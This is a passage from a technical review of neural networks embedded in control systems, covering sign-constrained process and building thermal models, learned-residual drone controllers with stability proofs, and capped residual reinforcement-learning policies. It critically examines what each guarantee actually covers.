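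Turner and Guiver write that their network was in use in over 30 polymer applications. They name one site, a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, run by the chemical company SABIC. A SABIC manager credits the controller with faster grade changes and less off-specification material but gives no figures, and the grade changes plotted in the paper are simulations. The same manager co-wrote *An Essential Evolution in Nonliner Polymer Production Control* (Turner, Devine and Versteeg, 2003), which describes the network as "intrinsically safe". The gain limits prove much less than that, because they concern the model's response, and a plant can become unsafe for many reasons unrelated to the sign of a gain.

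The best evidence comes from a customer, Dow. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes a Dow plant with seven reactors in a row, where a bounded derivative network had been in continuous use since October 2012. The plant is hard to control because laboratory results arrive every half day to a day, a change in reactor temperature takes two to seven days to affect the product, and some gains vary by a factor of up to 20. Dow already had a validated model of the chemical reactions, but the commercial software could not use it directly, so engineers ran the model about 50,000 times, trained the network on the results, and then adjusted the network with plant data. They also checked that its slopes had the same sign as the chemical model's across the operating range. In this case the correct signs came from known chemistry, and the network served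 as a fast substitute for the equations.

### Keeping the heating power out of the network

Buildings present the same problem, but their data is less informative. Heating runs when it is cold and cooling when it is hot, so the records contain almost no examples of heating in summer. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained a standard recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on data from a Swiss apartment. The network fitted the training data very well, but it sometimes predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

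Their alternative, the physically consistent neural network, splits the room temperature T into two parts, T = D + E. The energy account E follows simple physics:

E(k+1) = E(k) + a·u(k) − b·(T(k) − T_out(k)) − c·(T(k) − T_next(k)).

Here u is the heating power, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_next the temperature of the next room. The constants a, b and c set how strongly each affects the room. For cooling, u is negative and another constant, d, replaces a. The other part, D, comes from a free neural network f:

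D(k+1) = D(k) + f(D(k), z(k)),

where z contains the measured sunlight, the time of day, the day of the week and the month. D starts at the measured room temperature and E starts at zero. Adding the two equations gives

T(k+1) = (1 − b − c)·T(k) + a·u(k) + b·T_out(k) + c·T_next(k) + f(D(k), z(k)).

Now suppose the heating power is one unit higher at step k. The temperature at the next step rises by a. One step later, a fraction 1 − b − c of that rise remains, and the network's output is the same as before. After j steps the effect is therefore

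(1 − b − c)^(j−1)·a.

This is positive at every future step if a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. If b and c are both 0.001 and each step lasts 15 minutes, about 83% of the initial rise remains after a day. If b + c were 1.2, extra heating would warm the room at one step and cool it at the next. The same formula with b or c in place of a shows that a warmer outdoors or neighbouring room also warms the room.

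This proof shows that the signs hold whatever f has learned, even if it is untrained, as long as the constants meet the conditions. In the 2021 experiments, training did not enforce these conditions, but the constants met them anyway. A later version writes each constant as a positive starting value times an exponential, which keeps it positive throughout training. Its designers note that a further limit could keep b + c below 1.

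### What happens when the network gets the withheld inputs

The proof works because heating power and outdoor temperature are not inputs to the network. If heating power u were an input, its effect on the next temperature would be the sum of the gain a and the network's own response to u. A network response of −2a would then turn a correct gain of a into −a.

Withholding only the command from the network does not guarantee the right direction of response. Suppose the network receives the room temperature T but not the heating power. Extra heating still raises T at the next step, which changes the network's output. The effect on T after two steps is (1 − b − c + f_T)·a, where f_T is the slope of the network with respect to T. If 1 − b − c is 0.998 and f_T is −1.5, the effect is about −0.5a, so the model predicts that heating will cool the room. The earlier one-line hybrid, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k)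 + u(k) + n(x(k)), has the same weakness because the effect of u after two steps is 1.2 plus the slope of n, and this sum can be negative.

*Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) states the general condition that the network's inputs must not include the room temperatures, the heating power or the outdoor temperature. The paper also removes D from the inputs. D starts at the measured room temperature, so a network that received it could predict that a warmer start leads to a colder room.

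This suggests a design rule for other plants. The learned part should not receive any input whose effect must have a known sign, or any quantity which that input affects. Giving the network the reading of an electricity meter that also registers the heating would break the rule, even if the heating power were not itself an input.

The rule limits the model's flexibility. The basic model has one constant, a, for the effect of heating at all times, which would not suit a polymer reactor whose gains vary tenfold. Di Natale and his co-authors point out that the value of a could vary with outside conditions as long as it stays positive. A bounded derivative network is more flexible because it receives the controlled input and its gain can change with that input.

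Many building controllers set a valve opening rather than the heating power. The model then needs another function to convert the opening into heating power, and the proof holds only if that function always rises with the opening.

Sunlight data goes through the neural network, which doesn't guarantee the sign of its effect, so the model could predict that a sunnier afternoon will make the room colder. In 2021, Di Natale and colleagues gave two reasons for not constraining this sign. First, their sensor measures sunlight on a horizontal surface, which has a complicated relation to the heat that enters through a window. Second, the controller's commands don't affect sunlight, so the predicted effect of heating keeps its correct sign whatever the model predicts about sunlight. A wrong forecast of solar heat can still make a controller heat too early or too late, but the controller can use later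 measurements to correct the mistake.

### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

The Swiss apartment, in a research building near Zurich, had more than three years of records. The 2021 study modelled one bedroom in 15-minute steps over three days. It compared six physically consistent networks with five plain recurrent networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The plain networks fitted the training data too closely. Their average error was lower than that of the physically consistent networks on the training data (0.85 against 2.05, in thousandths of a squared normalised unit) but higher on held-out data (2.10 against 1.78). However, the two groups' held-out errors overlapped, and the best plain network, at 1.77, did about as well as the average physically consistent one.

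The study also compared its best network with a standard physics model that treats walls as resistances to heat flow and the room as a store of heat. The mean errors were:

| Time ahead | Physics model | Physically consistent network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.19 °C | 0.31 °C |
| 6 hours | 0.58 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 24 hours | 0.93 °C | 0.77 °C |
| 72 hours | 1.48 °C | 0.88 °C |

The network was less accurate than the physics model at first because it began each test by predicting the previous three hours, so its forecast could start from a slightly wrong temperature. After three days, its error was 40% lower. The comparison somewhat favors the network because its designers selected it for its accuracy on the same held-out data, and they acknowledge that a better physics model might exist. The physics model also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the network trained on whole three-day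 forecasts.

The 2022 study covered three rooms of the apartment and more types of model. It tested each of them on over 750 three-day periods:

| Model | Heating power is an input to the network | Signs guaranteed | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear physics model | No network | Yes | 1.79 °C |
| The same with a residual network | Yes | No | 1.79 °C |
| The same with a residual network that receives only sunlight and time | No | Yes | 1.50 °C |
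| Plain recurrent network | Yes | No | 1.27 °C |
| Recurrent network with a penalty for wrong signs | Yes | No | 1.37 °C |
| Physically consistent networks (three versions) | No | Yes | 1.17–1.25 °C |

The two residual models are the clearest test of the design rule because they differ only in their networks' inputs. Removing inputs reduced the error from 1.79 to 1.50 °C. The physically consistent networks were slightly more accurate than the plain one, so constraints need not reduce accuracy. But a small difference in a single apartment doesn't show that constraints generally improve accuracy.

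The plain network reached its error of 1.27 °C even though its forecasts were nearly the same with the heating on, the cooling on or both off. Di Natale and colleagues suspect this was possible because the apartment's controllers had always responded to the weather in similar ways, so the network could predict the room temperature from the weather alone. That works as long as the old controllers stay in use, but the network could not usefully predict what would happen if a new controller turned the heating off.

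The penalty weighted wrong signs heavily, but it only shrank the network's responses towards zero and left the share with the wrong sign unchanged. Iftakher and colleagues got a similar result on one of their artificial tasks.

A model can also get the sign of a response right but its size badly wrong. The linear physics model in the 2022 study had all the right signs but predicted almost no effect of heating, and a controller that divided by such a small gain would make enormous moves. In the 2021 study, the sign was guaranteed, but the size was largely the engineers' informed guess. They set the starting value of the constant *a* so that full heating would warm the room by 2 °C in four hours. After training, the figure was 2.01 °C, and the other constants had barely changed either.

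### Newer models in control loops

A model that forecasts accurately may still respond in the wrong direction, so more recent work tests the two separately. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), a benchmark for heating and cooling controllers, includes a model with separate network modules for different heat flows. Limits on the model's parameters keep the control gain positive, so more cooling always lowers the predicted air temperature. The benchmark counts a violation whenever a model predicts the opposite.

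*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Dong, 2025) uses a similar model as a practice environment, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The direction of the response is especially important here, because if cooling warmed the simulated room, the controller would learn to cool a real room that needed heat. Jiang and colleagues find that built-in constraints keep the model consistent, but unsuitable physical assumptions can make it less accurate.

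Tests on real equipment do not always use the models with the strongest guarantees. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) connected a learned model to a predictive controller for two small laboratory heaters. The controller brought both sensors to their target temperatures, even though it could use more heating power than appeared in any of the model's 250 training points. However, the researchers chose a version of the model they call "soft" for this test because it was accurate, so the result is evidence that the controller worked well, but not that guaranteeing the sign of the response helps.

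## When does a stability proof survive a learned term in a drone's dynamics?

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, gets extra lift when it flies close to the ground. Thrust that holds it steady at one metre pushes it upwards at ten centimetres, so it tends to float instead of landing. Formulas for this ground effect assume steady airflow, which a landing drone rarely has. The rest of the drone's motion follows well-known equations for a rigid body.

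Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, kept those equations and trained a residual network to predict the missing force. Their controller, Neural-Lander, is now a piece of history, but its stability proof is short, and later controllers reuse or repair it. The equation for the drone's velocity v is

m·dv/dt = m·g + f_u + f_a,

where m is the mass, g gravity, f_u the force from the rotors and f_a the unknown force from the surrounding air. To collect data, a pilot flew the drone by hand for just under six minutes, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m. Subtracting gravity and the rotor force from the measured mass times acceleration gave f_a at each moment. The network learned to predict it from the height, velocity, attitude (the way the drone is tilted and turned) and motor commands.

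The controller then cancels the predicted force, just as the controller for the one-line plant subtracted n(x). But the predicted force depends on the motor commands, which the controller has not yet computed.

### Spectral normalization

The proof requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and every layer but the last then sets negative results to zero. The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Setting negative numbers to zero never moves two points farther apart, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

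Suppose three layers have spectral norms of 4, 2 and 5. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 40. If the designers want a limit of 8, they divide each matrix by its spectral norm and multiply it by 8^(1/3) = 2. Each layer then has a spectral norm of 2, and the product is 8. Shi and colleagues apply this method, called spectral normalization, during training, so the network learns to fit the data within a limit that is guaranteed by construction.

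Neural-Lander relies on this limit to solve for the motor commands. Suppose the drone needs 14 N of lift, and the network predicts that ground effect will supply 1 + 0.2T newtons when the rotor thrust is T. The controller has to find a T for which

T = 14 − (1 + 0.2T).

It can put a guess into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. Starting from 14, this gives 10.2, 10.96 and 10.81, which approach the solution of 10.83. The error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. If the slope were 1.5 instead of 0.2, a first guess of 6 would give 4, 7, 2.5 and 9.25, which move further from the solution of 5.2.

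For the full drone, the method converges if

σ(B₀⁻¹)·L_a < 1.

Here B₀ is the matrix that converts motor commands into thrust and torque, σ(B₀⁻¹) is the largest change in command that one unit of force or torque can require, and L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant. This convergence proof assumes the drone's state is fixed. In flight, the controller does only one round per time step, starting from the previous command. Its prediction is therefore slightly out of date, which adds an error of at most L_a times the change in the command.

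### From a force error to a position error

The Lipschitz limit also makes the stability argument work. Take height alone, and let e be the difference between the drone's height and its target. Neural-Lander combines this error with its rate of change:

s = de/dt + Λ·e,

where Λ is a positive gain. If s is zero, e shrinks exponentially. The controller pushes against s with a second gain, K_v, and the equation of motion becomes

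m·ds/dt = −K_v·s + (network error) + (effect of using the previous command).

Shi and colleagues assume that the network error never exceeds some force ε_m and that the command changes by at most ρ·|s| per step. The last term is then at most L_a·ρ·|s|. Their Lyapunov function is ½·m·s², whose rate of change satisfies

d(½·m·s²)/dt ≤ −(K_v − L_a·ρ)·s² + ε_m·|s|.

As long as K_v is greater than L_a·ρ, the right-hand side is negative whenever |s| exceeds ε_m/(K_v − L_a·ρ), so |s| falls towards that value or below it. The definition of s also gives de/dt = −Λ·e + s, so the height error eventually shrinks to at most the limit on |s| divided by Λ. In three dimensions the gains are matrices, and the proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of each, written λ_min, which is the gain in the weakest direction. The final position error is at most

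ε_m / [λ_min(Λ)·(λ_min(K_v) − L_a·ρ)].

In an invented example in SI units, ε_m is 0.5 N, λ_min(K_v) is 5, L_a·ρ is 1 and λ_min(Λ) is 2. The limit is then 0.5/(2 × (5 − 1)) = 0.0625 m, or about 6 cm. If the network is wrong by 4 N in conditions outside its training data, the limit rises to 50 cm, which is useless for landing.

With these figures, the network improves the guarantee only if it removes more than 20% of the worst-case unmodelled force. Without a network, L_a is zero and ε_m is the whole unmodelled force, so a force of 0.625 N would give the same 6.25 cm limit.

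Shi and colleagues defend the assumption about ρ informally, arguing that the attitude and motor controllers run much faster than the position controller, so the command settles between updates. That reasoning supports a small constant limit on the change in the command, but the proof assumes a limit proportional to s. Such a limit would forbid any change in the command while the drone is exactly on course, even on a curved path. A simple fix is to assume instead that the command changes by at most a constant c. The final error is then at most (ε_m + L_a·c)/[λ_min(Λ)·λ_min(K_v)].

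### Where would the error bound come from?

The more serious difficulty is that a useful guarantee needs a value for ε_m, the upper limit on the network's error, and the paper does not give one. The proof assumes that this limit exists over a compact (closed and bounded) set of states and commands. That assumption is mild, since it holds whenever the real force and the network are both continuous.

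To support the assumption that the learned term's error is limited, Shi and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks generalise well to new data from almost the same distribution as the training set. Such results mostly concern average error, while the proof needs a bound on the worst case. Spectral normalization doesn't provide that bound either. It limits how quickly the prediction changes, but a network that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero and misses the entire ground effect. The paper also compares the predictions of normalized and unnormalized networks at descent speeds of 1–2 m/s, which the training flights did not include. The normalized network's predictions are smoother there, but this doesn't show that they are accurate. The stability theorem assumes a limited error in such conditions, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that guaranteed stability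 "also implies generalization to unseen domains".

Even a proven ε_m would hold only inside the chosen set, and the proof does not separately show that the drone stays there. A standard argument could show this. Suppose the drone starts exactly on its path, with e and s both zero, and the figures are as above. While the 0.5 N limit holds, the inequality keeps |s| at or below 0.125 m/s, so the height error stays within 6.25 cm and the error in vertical speed within 0.125 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.25 m/s. If engineers have established the limit for every state within these margins and slightly beyond them, the drone stays in the set for the whole flight, because to leave it would first have to exceed the margins while the limit still held, which the inequality rules out.

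The same check would have to cover attitude and motor commands, which are also inputs to the network. The proof assumes that a separate attitude controller works, and it does not account for the motors' maximum thrust. In Neural-Lander's landing tests, the target height jumped by a metre, so the margins would have been at least a metre wide. Establishing ε_m over such a region requires either a physical argument or dense measurements and a limit on how fast the real force can vary.

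### What happened in flight

The comparison controller was the same except that it assumed no ground effect. Over ten flights, it left the drone about 13 cm above the ground at the end of landing, while Neural-Lander reached the ground and cut sideways drift by up to 90%. Neural-Lander's final height error of zero slightly overstates its accuracy, because the ground stops a drone that descends too far. Part of the gain came from the network's flexibility, since a linear model reduced the height error but could not land the drone.

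In a second task, the drone flew an ellipse that passed low over a table and then off its edge, where the ground effect suddenly disappears. Shi and colleagues trained a new network for this task, with the drone's horizontal position as an extra input, and the height error fell from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. The network had in effect learned where the table stood. If someone had moved the table, the predictions would have been wrong, and limiting the network's weights could not have prevented that.

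The team also tried the controller without spectral normalization and found that it could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash, though they do not say how often this happened. This result supports limiting the Lipschitz constant but does not test whether the error bound holds.

### Drones above one another

A drone that flies beneath another meets its downwash, the air that the upper drone's rotors push down. When two 34-gram quadrotors hover 30 cm apart, the downwash adds the equivalent of 9 grams to the lower one's weight. In *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) trained networks with spectral normalization to predict this force from the relative positions and velocities of neighbouring drones. One small network processes each neighbour separately, and a second converts the sum of the results into a force, so the same model accepts any number of neighbours.

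Their controller also has an integral term, which adds up past position errors and pushes against the total, so a constant error in the predicted force causes no lasting position error. The final position error is at most d_m/[λ_min(Λ)²·λ_min(K)], where K has the role of K_v and d_m is the maximum rate at which the network's error can change. As in Neural-Lander, the proof assumes the limit d_m.

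The flight tests show what can happen when such an assumption fails. The drones swapped sides, so that for a moment they lined up vertically, 20–25 cm apart. The largest height errors over six repetitions were:

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 9.4 cm | 13.9 cm | 20.9 cm | 31.4 cm |
| Network trained on 2 drones | 2.7 cm | 15.0 cm | 29.4 cm | no result |
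| Network trained on up to 3 drones | 2.6 cm | 8.2 cm | 14.0 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Network trained on up to 4 drones | 2.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.2 cm | 15.0 cm |

With the network trained on two drones, a four-drone flight went about 40% worse than with no network. Shi and colleagues attribute this to missing data on how several downwashes combine. The network trained on up to three drones worked well with five. Both networks had spectral normalization, so a limited Lipschitz constant does not explain why only one extrapolated.

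The follow-up, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), mixed small and large drones. When a large drone passed over a small one, the small drone's median height error fell from 17 cm to 7 cm. The paper again assumes limits on the network's error and on its rate of change. It states that these limits follow from the Lipschitz constant for a fixed number of drones, "under standard training data distribution assumptions". The team then flew 16 drones together, some with up to 15 neighbours, although no drone had more than two in the training data. The stated assumptions do not cover this flight. The predictions became less accurate, but the largest height error of one small drone still fell from 15 cm to 10 cm.

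Shi and colleagues also use the network before take-off, to plan paths on which the predicted force on each drone stays below a limit. In simulation, plans made without the network sometimes led to forces nearly double the limit. But the simulator used the same learned model, so the result does not show that plans made with the network would keep real forces within the limit. Such planning could also help keep a flight inside a region where the network has been checked.

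### Leaving the command out of the network

Neural-Swarm's networks do not receive the motor commands, so the controller can compute the thrust directly. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (Hsieh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this exclusion a strict rule by allowing its network to use only the drones' positions and velocities.

The rule preserves a property called differential flatness. For an ordinary quadrotor, engineers can take the desired path and heading, together with their rates of change, and calculate the required thrust, tilt and torques by algebra. With a learned force f̂ that depends only on positions and velocities, the thrust is

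T = |m·(a − g) − f̂|,

where a is the desired acceleration. Everything on the right is known. If f̂ also depended on T, the unknown would appear on both sides, as it does in Neural-Lander. Flatness holds for any weights, provided the network is smooth enough to differentiate. This is a guarantee by construction that comes from withholding inputs, much like the guaranteed heating response in the building models. A flat model that predicts the wrong force still gives the wrong thrust, though.

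The restriction could reduce accuracy, because downwash may also depend on how the drones tilt. Hsieh and colleagues compensate by adding a simple physical formula for downwash to the network's output. In flights with two small quadrotors, their method used less than 30 seconds of training data and cut the average tracking error by 31% compared with controllers that ignored the interaction. It performed about as well as a predictive controller with an unrestricted network but needed a twentieth of the computation.

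### Adapting to wind

A network trained in calm air will be wrong in a gale. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, deal with this by splitting the predicted force into two factors:

f ≈ φ(x)·a.

The network φ describes how the force depends on the drone's motion, attitude and motor commands, and the coefficients a describe the current wind. The team trained φ on 12 minutes of flight in six steady wind speeds, up to 6.1 m/s. They also trained a second network to predict the wind speed from φ's output, and trained φ to make that prediction less accurate, which pushed the information about the wind into the coefficients. In flight, φ stays fixed and the controller keeps adjusting only the 12 coefficients, using the tracking error and the error in the predicted force.

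The final tracking error now depends on the part of the force that φ cannot represent even with the best coefficients, on measurement noise, and on the size of the coefficients and how fast they change. A wind stronger than any in the training data need not break the guarantee if φ still fits and only the coefficients differ. The proof still needs a bound on the part of the force that φ cannot represent.

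O'Connell and colleagues tested the controller, Neural-Fly, in a wind tunnel at up to twice the highest training speed. They compared it with several controllers that estimate the disturbance without a trained network. The mean position errors on a figure-of-eight course were:

| Wind speed | Best controller without a trained network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 4.2 cm | 2.9 cm |
| 4.2 m/s | 5.2 cm | 3.7 cm |
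| 8.5 m/s | 6.9 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 12.1 m/s | 10.1 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 m/s | 10.3 cm | 6.9 cm |

Neural-Fly performed best in every test, including the three conditions beyond its training range, but its lead shrank from 31% in still air to 14% in the fastest steady wind. A version whose φ came from a different, much lighter drone also beat the controllers without a trained network in every test, with an error of 9.4 cm at 12.1 m/s.

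### Correcting the network in flight

Newer residual models do not always come with a stability proof. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) penalizes the spectral norm in the training loss, which sets no firm limit on it. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) keeps training the residual network during flight, so an error bound established before take-off would no longer apply after an update. *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC* (2026) points out that the usual training losses do not discourage unphysical or destabilizing corrections. It proposes adding an energy-based penalty during training, which also sets no firm limit.

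The strongest recent proof in this line does not require ε_m. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) adds an extended state observer, a standard tool that estimates unknown forces in flight. The observer runs the known equations alongside the real drone and compares the predicted position with the measured one. If the drone keeps drifting upwards relative to the prediction, the observer raises its estimate of the upward force. In Neural-ESO, the network makes a quick first prediction of the unknown force, the observer estimates what the network missed, and the controller cancels the sum. A constant 4 N error in the network's prediction, which allowed a position error of 50 cm in the earlier example, causes no lasting position error here as long as the motors have thrust to spare.

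What matters now is how fast the network's error changes, because the observer needs time to follow it. If the real force changes at a rate of at most L₁ and the network has a Lipschitz constant of L_N, then

rate of change of the error ≤ L₁ + L_N·(rate of change of the network's inputs).

Engineers can enforce most of these conditions. Spectral normalization sets L_N, and the software limits how much the command changes per step, which also avoids Neural-Lander's awkward assumption about ρ. The network's inputs include the drone's position and velocity, so a feedback loop remains. Tracking errors change the network's prediction, which disturbs the observer, which causes further tracking errors. The loop's strength is proportional to L_N. Zhang and colleagues use a small-gain argument to show that the errors stay bounded if the loop is weak enough.

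They tested the controller in ordinary landings, landings with a slope placed nearby, and fast figure eights close to the ground in turbulent air. They report that it was more reliable than existing controllers during training, in use and after conditions changed. In new conditions, the sum of the network's prediction and the observer's correction also provides data for retraining the network.

The proof still depends on one assumption about the air, L₁. A drone that flies off the edge of a table loses the ground effect almost at once, so L₁ can be large, and the guaranteed error grows with it. The proof also doesn't account for how accurate the network is. The limit on the rate is L₁ for a network with constant output (L_N = 0), and any larger L_N raises it. The evidence that a good network helps therefore comes from the flights, since the theorem only limits the harm a bad one can do.

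## What can be proved when the network adds to the control command?

In the drone controllers, a network predicts a force and fixed equations turn the prediction into a command. A policy is a rule that picks a command for each state, and a residual policy adds a learned command directly to that of a hand-designed controller. Engineers can compare a predicted force with a measured one, but they can't measure what the right correction would have been. A proof therefore has to start from something other than the network's error.

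### The first residual policies

Two groups proposed the idea at about the same time. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The equations for the arm are well known, but those for contact and friction are not. A conventional controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and a network, which also received the positions of the blocks, added corrections. The network learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward for good results) in less than three hours on the real robot. When the standing blocks were straight, the arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with or without the network. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 15 of 20 with the network and 2 of 20 without.

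Johannink and colleagues state that a well-designed conventional controller makes the arm's errors shrink exponentially "if the learned controller is neglected". The proof therefore doesn't cover the combined controller they intended to run.

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, tested the method in simulation on hand-designed controllers with various faults. They set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so that the robot began with exactly the hand-designed behaviour. The approximate success rates were:

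| Task | What the original controller gets wrong | Original | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a slippery block | Assumes about five times more friction | 45% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | Reacts too strongly, so the arm oscillates | 50% | 100% |
| Drag a block with a hook | Relies on positions that are now noisy | 15% | 80% |
| Drag odd shapes over a bumpy table | Expects a cube and a flat table | 55% | just under 80% |

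A network that learned the two hook tasks from scratch made no progress. But starting the added command at zero protects the robot only until the first update. In Silver and colleagues' experiments, success rates fell early in training because the second network, which scores the commands, was still inaccurate, but they later recovered.

The hand-designed part can be very simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses a command proportional to the distance from the target, the same form as the controller u = −0.7x in the one-line plant.

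### Capping the correction

Adding a learned command r to that controller gives u = −0.7x + r, and the closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + r(x(k)) + d(x(k)).

If the network learns r = 0.7x, it cancels the controller exactly and leaves the uncontrolled plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + d(x(k)). With d at zero, an error of 0.1 then grows to 0.62 in ten steps. Even r = 0.6x makes the error grow. The hand-designed controller is still running and its stability proof is still correct, but that proof doesn't cover the system with the network added.

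A cap fixes this. If the last layer passes its result through tanh and multiplies it by β, then |r| ≤ β for any weights. The earlier calculation now gives

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + β + δ,

so |x| ends up at or below 2(β + δ), up to a margin as small as one likes. The proof needs δ, the bound on the unknown force, but nothing about what the network has learned. To keep the state within ±0.5, β + δ must not exceed 0.25. If δ is 0.1, the network may therefore add or subtract up to 0.15.

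The cap also limits how much the network can help. If the unknown force is 0.1 everywhere, the plant settles at 0.2 under the hand-designed controller alone. With a cap of 0.05, the best possible network brings this down to 0.1 and the worst raises it to 0.3. The network needs a cap of at least 0.1 to cancel the force completely, and at 0.1 the worst network can hold the plant at 0.4. The guarantee always gets looser as the cap rises because the proof has to cover the worst weights. Any benefit from the network shows up only in tests.

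In practice, limiting the network's correction can reduce performance only slightly. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of cap on eight simulated manipulation tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance. The cap was meant to make training work, not to prove anything, because large random corrections ruined precise movements and the robot then never earned a reward. Too small a cap could hurt the final success rate, and too large a cap slowed learning. Between those extremes, the choice hardly affected the final result. On one task, any cap from 0.1 to 0.5 led to similar success rates. The paper also found that only a few critical states needed correcting.

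### When the base controller is a network too

The calculation above relies on the factor 0.5, which comes from the hand-designed controller and the known equation. Many recent residual policies have no such factor. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes the shift from conventional controllers to base policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) reports that most residual methods still build on hand-designed control laws or demonstrated trajectories, though its own base policy is learned.

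Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, tested this newer kind on a humanoid robot that has two five-fingered hands and takes commands of 29 numbers. They froze a policy trained on about 1,000 demonstrations, then trained a small network on the robot itself to correct the policy's commands. Success at picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after about 15 minutes of robot data, and success at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 76 minutes. Singh and Caniot (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, restricted the correction further. Their method uses occasional human interventions to learn when to switch the correction on and which two or three of seven directions to explore. Average success on three precision tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

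Ankile and colleagues describe the frozen policy as an "implicit safety constraint", since policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. This is a useful observation about behaviour, but it doesn't establish a bound. Capping the correction guarantees only that the commands stay close to those of the frozen policy, which is itself unverified. The team also used force limits at the wrists and a check for collisions between the robot's own parts. They acknowledge that the robot cannot discover a fundamentally different strategy with this approach.

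Two papers on robots that must recover from faults or changed conditions limit the network's correction without guaranteeing that the robot will recover. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) treats a frozen learned policy as the stabilizing controller and bounds the size of the correction. Whether that policy does stabilize the robot has to be tested by experiment. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) limits the correction's inputs, weights and gain separately, which caps the correction by construction. It does not attempt global convergence guarantees, which it calls intractable for walking robots with unknown faults.

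### What Phy-DRL proves

Phy-DRL, short for physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning, aims for a safety proof without relying on a cap. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the plant as

s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k), a(k)),

where s is the state, a the command, A and B known matrices, and f whatever the linear model misses. The command is a = F·s + a_net, a fixed linear controller plus the network's correction.

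The function V(s) = sᵀPs measures safety, where the matrix P makes V positive everywhere except at the target. The states with V(s) ≤ 1 form the safety envelope, an ellipse (or ellipsoid, in higher dimensions) inside the designers' limits. If the network outputs zero and the linear model is exact, the next state is Ās, with Ā = A + BF. Standard software finds F and P such that V(Ās) < α·V(s) for every nonzero s, where α is a chosen number below 1. The linear controller would then shrink V at each step.

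The physics also enters the reward. Its main part is

ρ = V(Ās(k)) − V(s(k+1)),

the value of V that the linear model predicts without the network, minus the value that the plant actually reaches. The network earns more by pulling the plant further in than the linear controller would.

The theorem says that a plant that starts inside the envelope stays there if ρ ≥ α − 1 at every step. The proof takes one line:

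V(s(k+1)) = V(Ās(k)) − ρ ≤ α·V(s(k)) + (1 − α) ≤ 1.

For the one-line plant, let V = 4x², so that the envelope is ±0.5, and let α = 0.3. The condition becomes 4x(k+1)² ≤ x(k)² + 0.7. From x = 0.5 the next state must lie within ±0.487, and from x = 0 within ±0.418. The theorem therefore establishes little more than that a plant stays in the envelope if every step lands inside it with some margin. The mathematics is sound, but all the difficulty lies in showing that the real plant and the trained network together satisfy the condition.

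Training does not enforce the condition, because reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, and a policy can earn a high total while violating the condition in a rarely visited state. Someone therefore has to check the condition at every state in the envelope. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this, and describe the condition as "not yet ready for a practical testing procedure" because it needs this full coverage. They add that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the plant inside the envelope.

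*Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Safety Guarantee* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method. It states the requirement as an assumed upper bound on −ρ, a quantity that combines the model's mismatch with the network's command. It suggests finding the bound by learning the mismatch from plant data, but a finite number of samples does not bound the worst case.

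A cap would help here, because whether the condition holds would then depend only on δ. In the example, it holds at every state and for all weights if β + δ ≤ 0.237, slightly less than the 0.25 found above. However, the cap would again confine the network to small corrections.

The experiments support the method as a way to train controllers. The first task was to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using a linear model that deliberately ignored friction and assumed small angles. The linear controller alone failed from a starting point inside the envelope. After 75,000 training steps, Phy-DRL kept the cart and pole inside the envelope in the tests. A network trained without the linear controller was safe from a much smaller set of starting points, even after 200,000 steps. With α at 0.98, the condition allowed V to exceed the linear model's prediction by at most 0.02 per step. Cao and colleagues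 report that the condition held in the final training episode, a single run.

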